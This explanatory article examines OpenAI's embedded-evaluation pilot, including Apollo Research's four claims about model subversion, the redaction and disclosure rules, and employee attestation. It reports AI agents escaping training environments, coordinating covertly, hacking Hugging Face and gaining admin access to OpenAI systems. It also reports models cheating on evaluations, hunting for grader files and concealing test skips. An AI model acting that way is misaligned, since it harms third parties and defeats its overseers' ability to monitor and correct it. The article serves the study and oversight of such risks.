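# Public reporting and meta-transparency in OpenAI's embedded evaluations

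## How outside evaluators came to work inside OpenAI

In an embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside an AI company to assess its models and safeguards, with access to some of its internal models, records and people. OpenAI calls this an "embedded assessment" and the organisations that do it "assessors", though most other people call them evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a first round with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce will write public reports, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material before publication.

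### Evaluations, claims and checkpoints

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or what it tends to do without exact instructions. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. They might also set up a situation in which cheating would help the model succeed, then read the record of what it did. Outside evaluators mostly check what the company already believes about its product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence for them.

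A safety claim is an assertion specific enough for evidence to count against it, unlike "The model is safe." One example is "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI text that includes this among four claims Apollo will assess. Subversion here means a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors, and alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A safety case is a developer's larger argument, built from many such claims and the evidence for each, that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as a big training run.

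Part of the evidence comes from a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI explains in the system card for o3, the document on testing that accompanies the model's release, that it trains such models with large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains, which means rewarding the model for good results. The chain of thought sometimes contains a plan to cheat in plain language, so companies run monitors over the text and evaluators want to read it raw.

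Developers save copies of a large model, called checkpoints, during its long training. An early checkpoint can behave quite differently from the last one, so a series of them shows when an unwanted behavior appeared and perhaps what caused it. Outsiders had tested unfinished models well before 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers, including METR and Apollo, had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) mentions similar work on o1, an older model, before its release. But this testing was done in the run-up to a launch, and the evaluators generally had access only to the model, not to the training data, the monitoring records or the people who had built it.

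### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Companies also use their models internally before they sell them, sometimes for months. During this internal deployment, the model writes the company's code, runs its experiments and helps to build the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise in this period. Before its public release, a misaligned model might set up a "rogue deployment", running inside the company outside anyone's control, or poison the training of its successor.

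Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Questioning a finished model can't show whether the monitors cover every place where it runs, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument on 29 September 2026, so it was arguing for its own line of work, but events that summer had given it a good example.

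On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The fullest chronology here comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The coalition is unsympathetic to the company, but its account draws heavily on material OpenAI released. In the spring, models in training had learned to exploit their training environment to reach the internet. From 12 May, agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) were trading messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team at the company noticed that month but did not understand what was happening. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server, accidentally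 wiping the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Roughly 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found another channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Over one weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions, including running code on the platform's production servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The company later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in ...".

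As Apollo points out, testing the final checkpoint could not have caught any of this because no final checkpoint existed yet. The failures lay in the test environment, in gaps between monitors, and in decisions staff made under time pressure or with incomplete information. An embedded evaluator might have missed them too, since OpenAI's own employees had access and saw the message board in May but did not understand what it meant. An outsider could have provided a second reading without a deadline to meet, and a way to tell people outside the company.

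### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, moved first. On Saturday 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

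Amodei's remedy was "pacing the frontier", meaning that companies would keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Such a promise means little if nobody can check it, so his three-step plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

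Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that, according to Amodei, evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The publication term is the relevant comparison for OpenAI's agreements. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that he wanted legislation to cover them too.

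Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei with a pledge of his own, which Mowshowitz dates to the same day, 12 September. In a post on X, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Much of the later argument depends on that wording. OpenAI had not yet named any evaluators or published terms.

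### The White House Accord

A political response followed within weeks. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. The other five companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

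*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories accepted. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems found. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved. The Accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

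Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories did not define who may carry out an assessment under the third layer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. An auditor who spent a week with a company's paperwork could arguably satisfy the third layer without having employee-like access.

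OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger of its two promises, though he hopes he is wrong.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on Monday 16 November, named the four organisations and set out protocols for scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the assessment, evaluators would get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible. The first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use, the stages at which the Hugging Face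 incident had developed.

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, studies scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations know each other well and have already published joint research on training against scheming. Their familiarity should save Apollo some time, but readers should also be aware of it.

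METR is a research organisation that tests advanced models and investigates AI incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Amodei had named it as an example of the kind of evaluator he meant. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying how models behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space.

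Goodfire differs from the other outside evaluators. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs, and its findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

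Within two days, safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

### The Safety and Security Committee

When an evaluator and OpenAI disagree, the last body inside the organisation that can consider the dispute is the Safety and Security Committee. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. That business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured a role for the committee in overseeing the company's safety and security practices, with the power to require safeguards and to halt a model's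 release.

The committee has used some of that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Its independence from the company is less clear. Not For Private Gain reported in September that Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board, that the committee consisted of part-time board members, and that there was no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier security failures before the Hugging Face attack.

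Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary, and will give it complete, unredacted findings. Readers outside OpenAI will get the version produced after the company has requested redactions. As a partial remedy, Apollo has negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine or disclose, which it calls meta-transparency. It remains an open question what the public can learn from evaluators whose reports OpenAI may edit, even with that right.

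## What Apollo Research will publish

Apollo will publish two reports from its four months inside OpenAI. One will cover training incentives, meaning the kinds of behaviour that training rewards. The other will cover evaluations, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning. Apollo set out these terms in a thread on X, which Mowshowitz quotes. In each report, Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

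The team of six will work under what Apollo Research calls "scoped rules of access", which limit it to certain models, records and people. OpenAI has divided the assessment into two stages. For the first, it has promised selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased, along with relevant training data, evaluation results and records of training interventions. Apollo will also see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, talk to researchers who can give context, and run its own tests on OpenAI's computers. But someone has to decide which checkpoints and data to include, and the worst behaviour could easily be in what is left out.

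### The four claims

Apollo had decided what it wanted to test about six weeks before it announced the pilot. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to go on building frontier AI safely. People use the word "scheming" for a range of different things, so Apollo narrowed the question to subversion. In 2024 it had shown that frontier models were capable of scheming in controlled settings. That left open how inclined they are to do it, which is what the four claims are about. In the pilot they run roughly as follows:

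1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, in this case by trying to provoke a model into subversion.

Two of these claims were stronger when Apollo first published them. In October, Apollo said that strong evaluations "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". The pilot's version covers only what happens in the tests, and leaves the reader to infer how the model behaves elsewhere. Apollo also said in October that the reasoning "would be detected", whereas now it need only be detectable. Detectable reasoning can go undetected if nobody monitors it, and nobody monitored the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. The change may just be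 loose wording. OpenAI's description of Apollo's task includes whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect covert behaviour, so Apollo may well test the stronger version.

### Training and testing

If a model can get a better score by switching off a check than by passing it, reinforcement learning will teach it to switch off checks, whatever the developer intended. To support the claim that training does not reward subverting oversight, Apollo would have to search the training tasks and their graders for cases where undermining oversight scored higher than honest work. Apollo could also use checkpoints as evidence, since any subversion that training rewards should become more common as training goes on. A single task that reliably rewarded subversion would refute the claim for that training run.

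Earlier research gives some reason for worry. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly shown that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A post on OpenAI's alignment research site describes a related trend in o3 and newer models, which reasoned more about the "meta" aspects of a scenario as capabilities training continued. A habit of pleasing the grader could turn into subversion if the grader ever rewarded subversion.

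Large training runs use many tasks, and Apollo can't clear the ones it hasn't seen, so its conclusions depend on how much of the training it can examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI took the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could settle a fraction of the claim about training and would have very little evidence on the other three claims.

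The claim about testing looks easier to check, because Apollo can run the tests itself. One clear and repeatable attempt at subversion would refute it. People might disagree about what counts as an attempt, since a model that deletes a monitoring file while tidying a folder may only have been careless. Its chain of thought would help show whether the deletion was deliberate. If thousands of hard tests produced no attempts, the claim would stand as worded.

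How reassuring that is depends on evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of awareness was 1–2% in Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed the awareness and fell when they added it. These figures are a year old, and newer models probably notice tests more often.

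A convincing clean result would therefore need evidence that the models took the tests for real work, or that they behaved just as well after researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. Apollo would need the raw chain of thought to show the first, and a way to alter the models' internal workings to show the second. Without either, it couldn't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that had recognized the test.

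### Internal use and detection

A partial search cannot establish that no model has ever attempted subversion during internal use, although one genuine attempt would refute the claim. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempts, it could be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 sessions (the standard upper limit is three divided by the number of cases checked). If the models had run ten million sessions, that result would still be compatible with as many as 3,000 attempts. The estimate also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it read and that OpenAI had kept a record of every session.

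Both assumptions are shaky. OpenAI has already lost one useful record, the agents' message board, which it accidentally wiped in July. The flagged behaviour that Apollo will receive shows only what the monitors noticed, and they would probably have missed a successful attempt at subversion. Staff sometimes notice things that monitors don't, as one team did in May, and might mention them to colleagues, most likely on OpenAI's internal Slack. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the outside evaluators could read that Slack.

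The strongest support Apollo could reasonably offer for the claim that "models have not attempted subversion" is a thorough search with a known success rate. For instance, it might report that it searched all the surviving records from a certain period, using a method that catches nine in ten planted attempts, and found nothing. That would be useful, but it is a weaker statement than the claim itself.

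The agents in the Hugging Face attack broke into OpenAI's own research systems, which on a plain reading was an attempt to undermine control. If the break-in counts as internal use, the claim about internal use was already false for those models before Apollo arrived. If it counts as an evaluation, the claim about testing is false instead, because an evaluation has elicited subversion. The four claims can only be true of particular models over a particular period, and OpenAI's wording specifies neither. Apollo will have to specify both in its reports, or readers won't know what it has cleared.

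The other claims also depend on detectability, because a search that can't detect subversion will never find any. Apollo could test detectability by planting subversive reasoning in ordinary records and counting how often the monitors catch it. It would also have to check that the monitors run everywhere the models work. A high catch rate and full coverage would support the detectability claim, to the extent that the planted examples resemble real subversion. A model that carried out a subversive act while its chain of thought looked innocent, or was too garbled to follow, would refute it.

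Apollo and OpenAI ran into this dependence in their 2025 study of scheming. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that they relied heavily on the chain of thought to work out the models' motives, and warned that training practices that make it less transparent could hide misalignment instead of removing it. If Apollo sees only summaries of the reasoning, or doesn't get a full list of where the monitors run, it will have to leave the question of detection open. A search of internal use that found no problems would then be much less informative too.

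### Meta-transparency

Apollo's right to meta-transparency covers the overall conditions of its work: what it examined, what OpenAI refused or removed, and how that affects its conclusions. Apollo can also describe how a redaction affects a reader's ability to assess those conclusions, and it can report that OpenAI declined to give an attestation, a formal statement confirming something an employee told the evaluators.

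Disclosing the conditions an evaluator worked under is different from publishing its findings or the evidence for them. METR (2026) published all three in a short post about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested before release. It reported detecting cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. As evidence, it described some of the cheating, including a task in which the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A note at the top disclosed the conditions, which were that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

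If METR had published only its finding, readers would have had to take its word for the cheating. The examples let them judge the cheating for themselves. Without the note, they would not have known that OpenAI had a veto over the text. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for standardising this kind of disclosure, found that most existing evaluation reports omitted crucial context such as conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

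Apollo calls its right to disclose the conditions of its evaluation an essential part of the pilot. The case for this right is clearest when a report finds no problems. Apollo could write "We found no evidence of subversion" after searching everything OpenAI holds or after an afternoon with three checkpoints, and readers who didn't know the conditions couldn't tell which. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, says more generally that disclosure should let readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits.

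Apollo also has its own reasons to report gaps in access. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its results, and a contract that made it keep quiet about large gaps in access could do that. In September 2026, Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo can't force OpenAI to hand over a record, but it can tell the public that it asked for the record and didn't get it, which makes a refusal more damaging for OpenAI.

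The right has two weaknesses. Apollo can only describe the gaps it knows about, and it may never learn that a certain log or training task exists. Describing a gap also doesn't restore the evidence OpenAI removed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks access to evidence matters a great deal because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The public might reasonably accept an auditor's verdict in a mature field, but Cotra argues that in this one other researchers need the evidence to develop standards that don't rely on opaque judgment. If OpenAI redacts the transcripts behind a conclusion, Apollo can explain that they are missing and why they mattered,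 but outside readers can't check whether Apollo read them correctly.

### Apollo's own standard

Apollo is free to discuss the pilot's conditions and has already done so. In September, it argued that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". The pilot offers much less, and EconoTimes reports that Apollo has said the terms do not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the arrangement on X, writing that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing timely safety claims.

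Both may be right, since access can be deep in a few places and absent in others. Such uneven access weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones. If Apollo finds a model subverting its developers in one part of OpenAI, that finding stands however little else the team saw, but if it finds nothing there, models could still be doing so in the parts of the company it didn't examine.

Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms gives no publication date for either report. If the four months began with the announcement on 16 November, they would end in mid-March 2027, but OpenAI's review could delay publication. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes list the access for the first stage but not the second. The two stages probably match the two reports, in which case three of the four claims depend on access that OpenAI has not yet specified.

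Readers should also expect Apollo Research's reports to disclose whether OpenAI is paying for this pilot, and how much. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market rate, but it refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from them.

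## What OpenAI may remove or delay

OpenAI will see Apollo's reports before the public does. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, and it wants time to fix serious flaws before anyone publishes them. If Apollo objects to a redaction, the two will presumably have to settle the disagreement, or take it to someone more senior, before the passage can appear.

### The redaction rule

Apollo summarised the central rule in the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The company can ask for cuts to anything confidential, even the evidence for a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can then tell readers what difference the cuts make. (What employees tell the evaluators falls under a separate rule, which requires an attestation from OpenAI or independent proof.)

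The word "simply" leaves room for OpenAI to remove an embarrassing finding for some other reason. Suppose Apollo finds that an unreleased model tried to switch off one of its monitors. Embarrassment would not be an acceptable reason for OpenAI to remove the finding, but the fact that it reveals something about a model competitors know nothing about might be. Apollo's summary doesn't exempt any finding from redaction if OpenAI has another reason to remove it.

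The rule therefore depends on OpenAI's motive, which is hard to prove. Apollo's best evidence would be a pattern of requests. If OpenAI asked to remove a grader's details from unfavourable findings but left equally detailed material in favourable ones, confidentiality would look like a pretext. Readers will never see the requests, so only Apollo could notice this. It could publish how many redactions OpenAI requested, what kind they were, and how many were in passages critical of the company. Its right to describe the conditions of its work ought to cover that.

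### Whether a request binds Apollo

On 4 December EconoTimes wrote that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information from Apollo's final report. Apollo's own wording is weaker, since OpenAI may only "request" a removal. Apollo does not state in its summary whether it can refuse such a request or who decides what is confidential.

Transluce's terms suggest that OpenAI's redaction requests are binding in practice. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI has the right to receive the report in advance and to request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce lists this as one of two "important restrictions" on its control and warns that it could limit how much of its evidence it can share. Transluce would hardly need to give that warning if it were free to refuse. It would also have been odd for Apollo to negotiate a right to explain the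 effect of redactions if it could decline them all. Most likely, Apollo can argue against a redaction but has to comply if OpenAI insists.

"Non-public information" is also a very wide category. The purpose of embedding evaluators is to let them see things the public can't, so almost anything new in Transluce's report could qualify. Apollo's term, "confidential information", sounds narrower, but it may not be if OpenAI decides what counts as confidential.

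OpenAI needs a better reason than embarrassment to remove one of Apollo's findings, and Apollo can tell readers about the removal, so this power is still not a veto over the findings. OpenAI has held real vetoes in the past. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside testers needed its prior approval to publish results from before a model's release, and that it had the final say over the text of its system cards. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol was also subject to a veto. A veto like that lets a company block a finding for any reason or none, and may also let it keep readers from learning that the finding existed. OpenAI's power over confidential evidence does come close to a veto, however, and "may remove" is a fair description of it.

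Anthropic has promised to give up editorial control over its evaluators' findings. This may differ less from OpenAI's approach than it seems, because Transluce also has editorial control over its findings and still has to deal with redaction requests.

### Why OpenAI wants confidentiality

OpenAI has good reasons for wanting some control over these reports. Its training methods are valuable to competitors, and a rival that reads how a grader works can build the same one. Nobody can undo publication. The evaluators will also see source code, training data and unreleased models, and no company would show outsiders all of that if they could publish whatever they liked. On this view, the evaluators get this access because OpenAI can redact their reports. They publish a smaller share of what they learn, but they learn much more, so their conclusions rest on better evidence than a fully publishable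 assessment could offer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a related argument that embedding allows deeper assessments while keeping the access under stronger security controls.

Some details would be dangerous to publish even if they had no commercial value. A list of the places where OpenAI's monitors don't run would show an attacker where to act unseen. A misaligned model could also use the list, and might learn it if OpenAI later trained the model on text that included the report.

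Some of these reasons last longer than others. Once OpenAI has closed a gap in the monitors, it no longer needs to keep that gap secret, so a redaction made for security ought to expire. A training method, however, can stay valuable for years. Apollo could reasonably ask OpenAI to give its reason for each redaction and to restore the text when that reason no longer applies.

### What a redaction can do to a finding

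The main objection to the rule is that OpenAI could follow it to the letter and still leave Apollo with a finding that no outsider can check. An invented example shows how. Imagine that Apollo studied a training task in which a model repairs faulty software, and that its draft included this passage:

> The grader awarded up to ten points for a repair and deducted three if the model reported that it had skipped a test. We examined 4,000 attempts in which the model skipped a test. It averaged 5.8 points when it reported the skip and 8.8 when it did not. The share of these attempts in which it did not report the skip rose from 12% at the third checkpoint to 61% at the fourteenth. We conclude that the reward favoured concealing skipped tests.

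OpenAI answers that the design of the grader, the scores and the checkpoint figures are confidential. The published version might then read:

> We examined attempts at one training task in which the model skipped a test. [Redacted.] We conclude that the reward favoured concealment.

The published version keeps the finding, as the rule requires, but omits the evidence for it. The draft showed that the silent attempts scored three points more, exactly the size of the deduction, so the deduction alone could account for the gap. It also showed that the model concealed more as training went on, as it would if it were learning to conceal. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the effect is large or trivial, or test an innocent explanation. OpenAI might even publicly disagree with Apollo's interpretation, and Apollo couldn't publish the figures that would settle the argument.

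Apollo could attach a notice, also invented here:

> At OpenAI's request, we removed the grader's scoring rule, the scores and the figures for each checkpoint. We saw this evidence in full and stand by our conclusion. Without it, readers cannot check the conclusion or judge the size of the effect.

With the notice, readers at least know that Apollo based its conclusion on numbers and that OpenAI asked for their removal. Removing only the scoring rule would help readers more, because they would still see the best evidence that the model had learned to conceal. A competitor might learn something from the rule, but very little from knowing that concealment rose from 12% to 61%. Apollo could also offer to round the figures or describe the task more vaguely. If OpenAI rejects such changes and insists on removing everything, its claim to be protecting a secret becomes harder to believe.

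This problem especially affects findings about training. If Apollo reports that a public model behaves badly in a certain test, other researchers can try a similar test. But they can't rerun OpenAI's training, so they depend on the evidence Apollo publishes to judge a claim about what training rewarded.

OpenAI can also publish its own confidential data whenever it likes, a freedom that Apollo gives up. For example, Mowshowitz says that some time after the November announcement, the company released data on its models' perplexity over time (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text), which he calls an excellent sign. More data is welcome, but a company that can publish the figures that help it and ask for the others to be removed from a report will have an advantage in any public argument over that report.

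OpenAI has a selfish reason to limit what it removes or delays, at least while people are watching. It wrote in 2025 that it invites outside experts partly to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards. The pilot will do little for that trust if the critical passages of Apollo's reports are published full of gaps, with a notice beside each one.

### The disclosure period

A disclosure period is the time a company gets to read a report and fix problems before publication. In September, OpenAI included time to fix findings among its seven principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The protocols that OpenAI published in November have a section on "responsible disclosure periods". Neither Apollo's summary nor Transluce's announcement gives a number of days.

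The practice comes from cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells the maker first, so that attackers don't learn about it before a fix exists. Evaluators also accept the principle. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the organisation to warning developers of serious flaws before publishing them, where the warning is reasonably likely to reduce harm. Transluce also wants to preserve its freedom to publish and developers' incentive to fix flaws. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to have such a policy.

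Transluce distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could soon exploit to do concrete harm, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. A universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for almost any request, can qualify. Most of what Transluce finds is behavioural flaws, which include patterns that make a system less reliable or trustworthy. The usual cybersecurity approach, which includes warning the developer in advance, applies mainly to vulnerabilities.

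By this definition, most of what Apollo is looking for would be behavioural. If a model tends to undermine its monitors, outsiders have no obvious way to exploit that, and OpenAI can't simply install a patch. It might need months of retraining, and even then might not know whether the tendency had gone or the model had only learned to hide it, so waiting for a fix could delay publication indefinitely. A gap in the monitors' coverage is much closer to an ordinary security hole, and OpenAI has a good case for closing it before Apollo discloses it. Apollo's report on internal deployment and detection could easily contain both kinds of finding, in which case it would make sense to hold back the passage about the gap for a few weeks and publish the rest.

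Delay does the most damage when the model is still in training. During the delay, OpenAI could finish the model, use it inside the company and have it help build its successor. Apollo's warning would then reach the public after the decisions it might have influenced. A prompt report can have an effect within weeks. METR published an assessment on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and by 18 November NPR was reporting that it had led to calls for new regulation. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. Two reports from a four-month stay would match that pace only if the disclosure period is short.

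In its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines for flaws it reports to other software makers. It may publish with the maker's permission, or without it if, for example, there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker has not acted with appropriate diligence, or disclosure is essential to protect safety or the public interest.

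Apollo mentions no exceptions of this kind in its summary, but they would be worth having. If OpenAI stopped working on a fix, or a model began to do in real use what Apollo had seen it do in tests, Apollo's reasons for publishing early would be as good as the ones OpenAI accepts for itself.

### Disputes and the committee

OpenAI's November protocols also cover dispute resolution. Transluce says that disagreements in its pilot go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. Apollo's summary doesn't describe a route for disputes, but Apollo's is probably similar because the protocols apply to the whole programme.

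At the lower levels, OpenAI judges its own requests. The committee is further from the company's daily business, but it is still part of the OpenAI organisation, and Transluce names no outside arbitrator who could overrule it. Transluce also doesn't mention any deadlines. Its pilot lasts six weeks, so a dispute about access that took three weeks to resolve would use up half of it. A dispute about redactions is more likely to come at the end, when it would delay the report.

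Evaluators may also hesitate to start a dispute. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. An evaluator who disputes a redaction in January may be negotiating the next stay with OpenAI that same month, and might accept a doubtful request to keep the talks friendly.

An evaluator that does reach the committee may find it useful to appeal to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026) says the restructuring agreements require the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only that mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. It says this duty covers every committee member except the chair. If a dispute over a redaction counts as a safety decision, OpenAI would find it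 hard to defend removing important evidence merely because publishing it would cost the company money. OpenAI could still argue that secrecy serves the mission, perhaps by keeping powerful methods away from careless rivals, or that the wording of a report isn't a safety decision at all.

The committee can judge a redaction properly only if it sees the original text. It will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings whether or not there is a dispute, presumably including the results on internal-only models that Transluce may not publish. Its members can then compare the two versions to see whether OpenAI removed trade secrets or unfavorable results. Apollo doesn't mention such a delivery in its summary, although its reports on training will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Without a full copy from Apollo, the committee might have to ask OpenAI's own staff what they had removed.

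## Conversations with employees and the attestation rule

OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material from a report, but a stricter rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. An engineer may know things that aren't recorded anywhere, such as which alarms her team has learned to ignore. Apollo can listen to her, but it can't publish what she says if her word is the only evidence for it.

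### How the rule works

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo "cannot publish information based on employee discussions" unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo establishes the finding independently.

When an employee tells an evaluator something relevant to one of the four claims, Apollo can look for proof in the records it has access to or run its own test. If it finds proof, it can publish the finding, though OpenAI may still request redactions of the written evidence. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave the information out, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's summary doesn't require it to look for proof first, so it could also start by asking OpenAI to attest.

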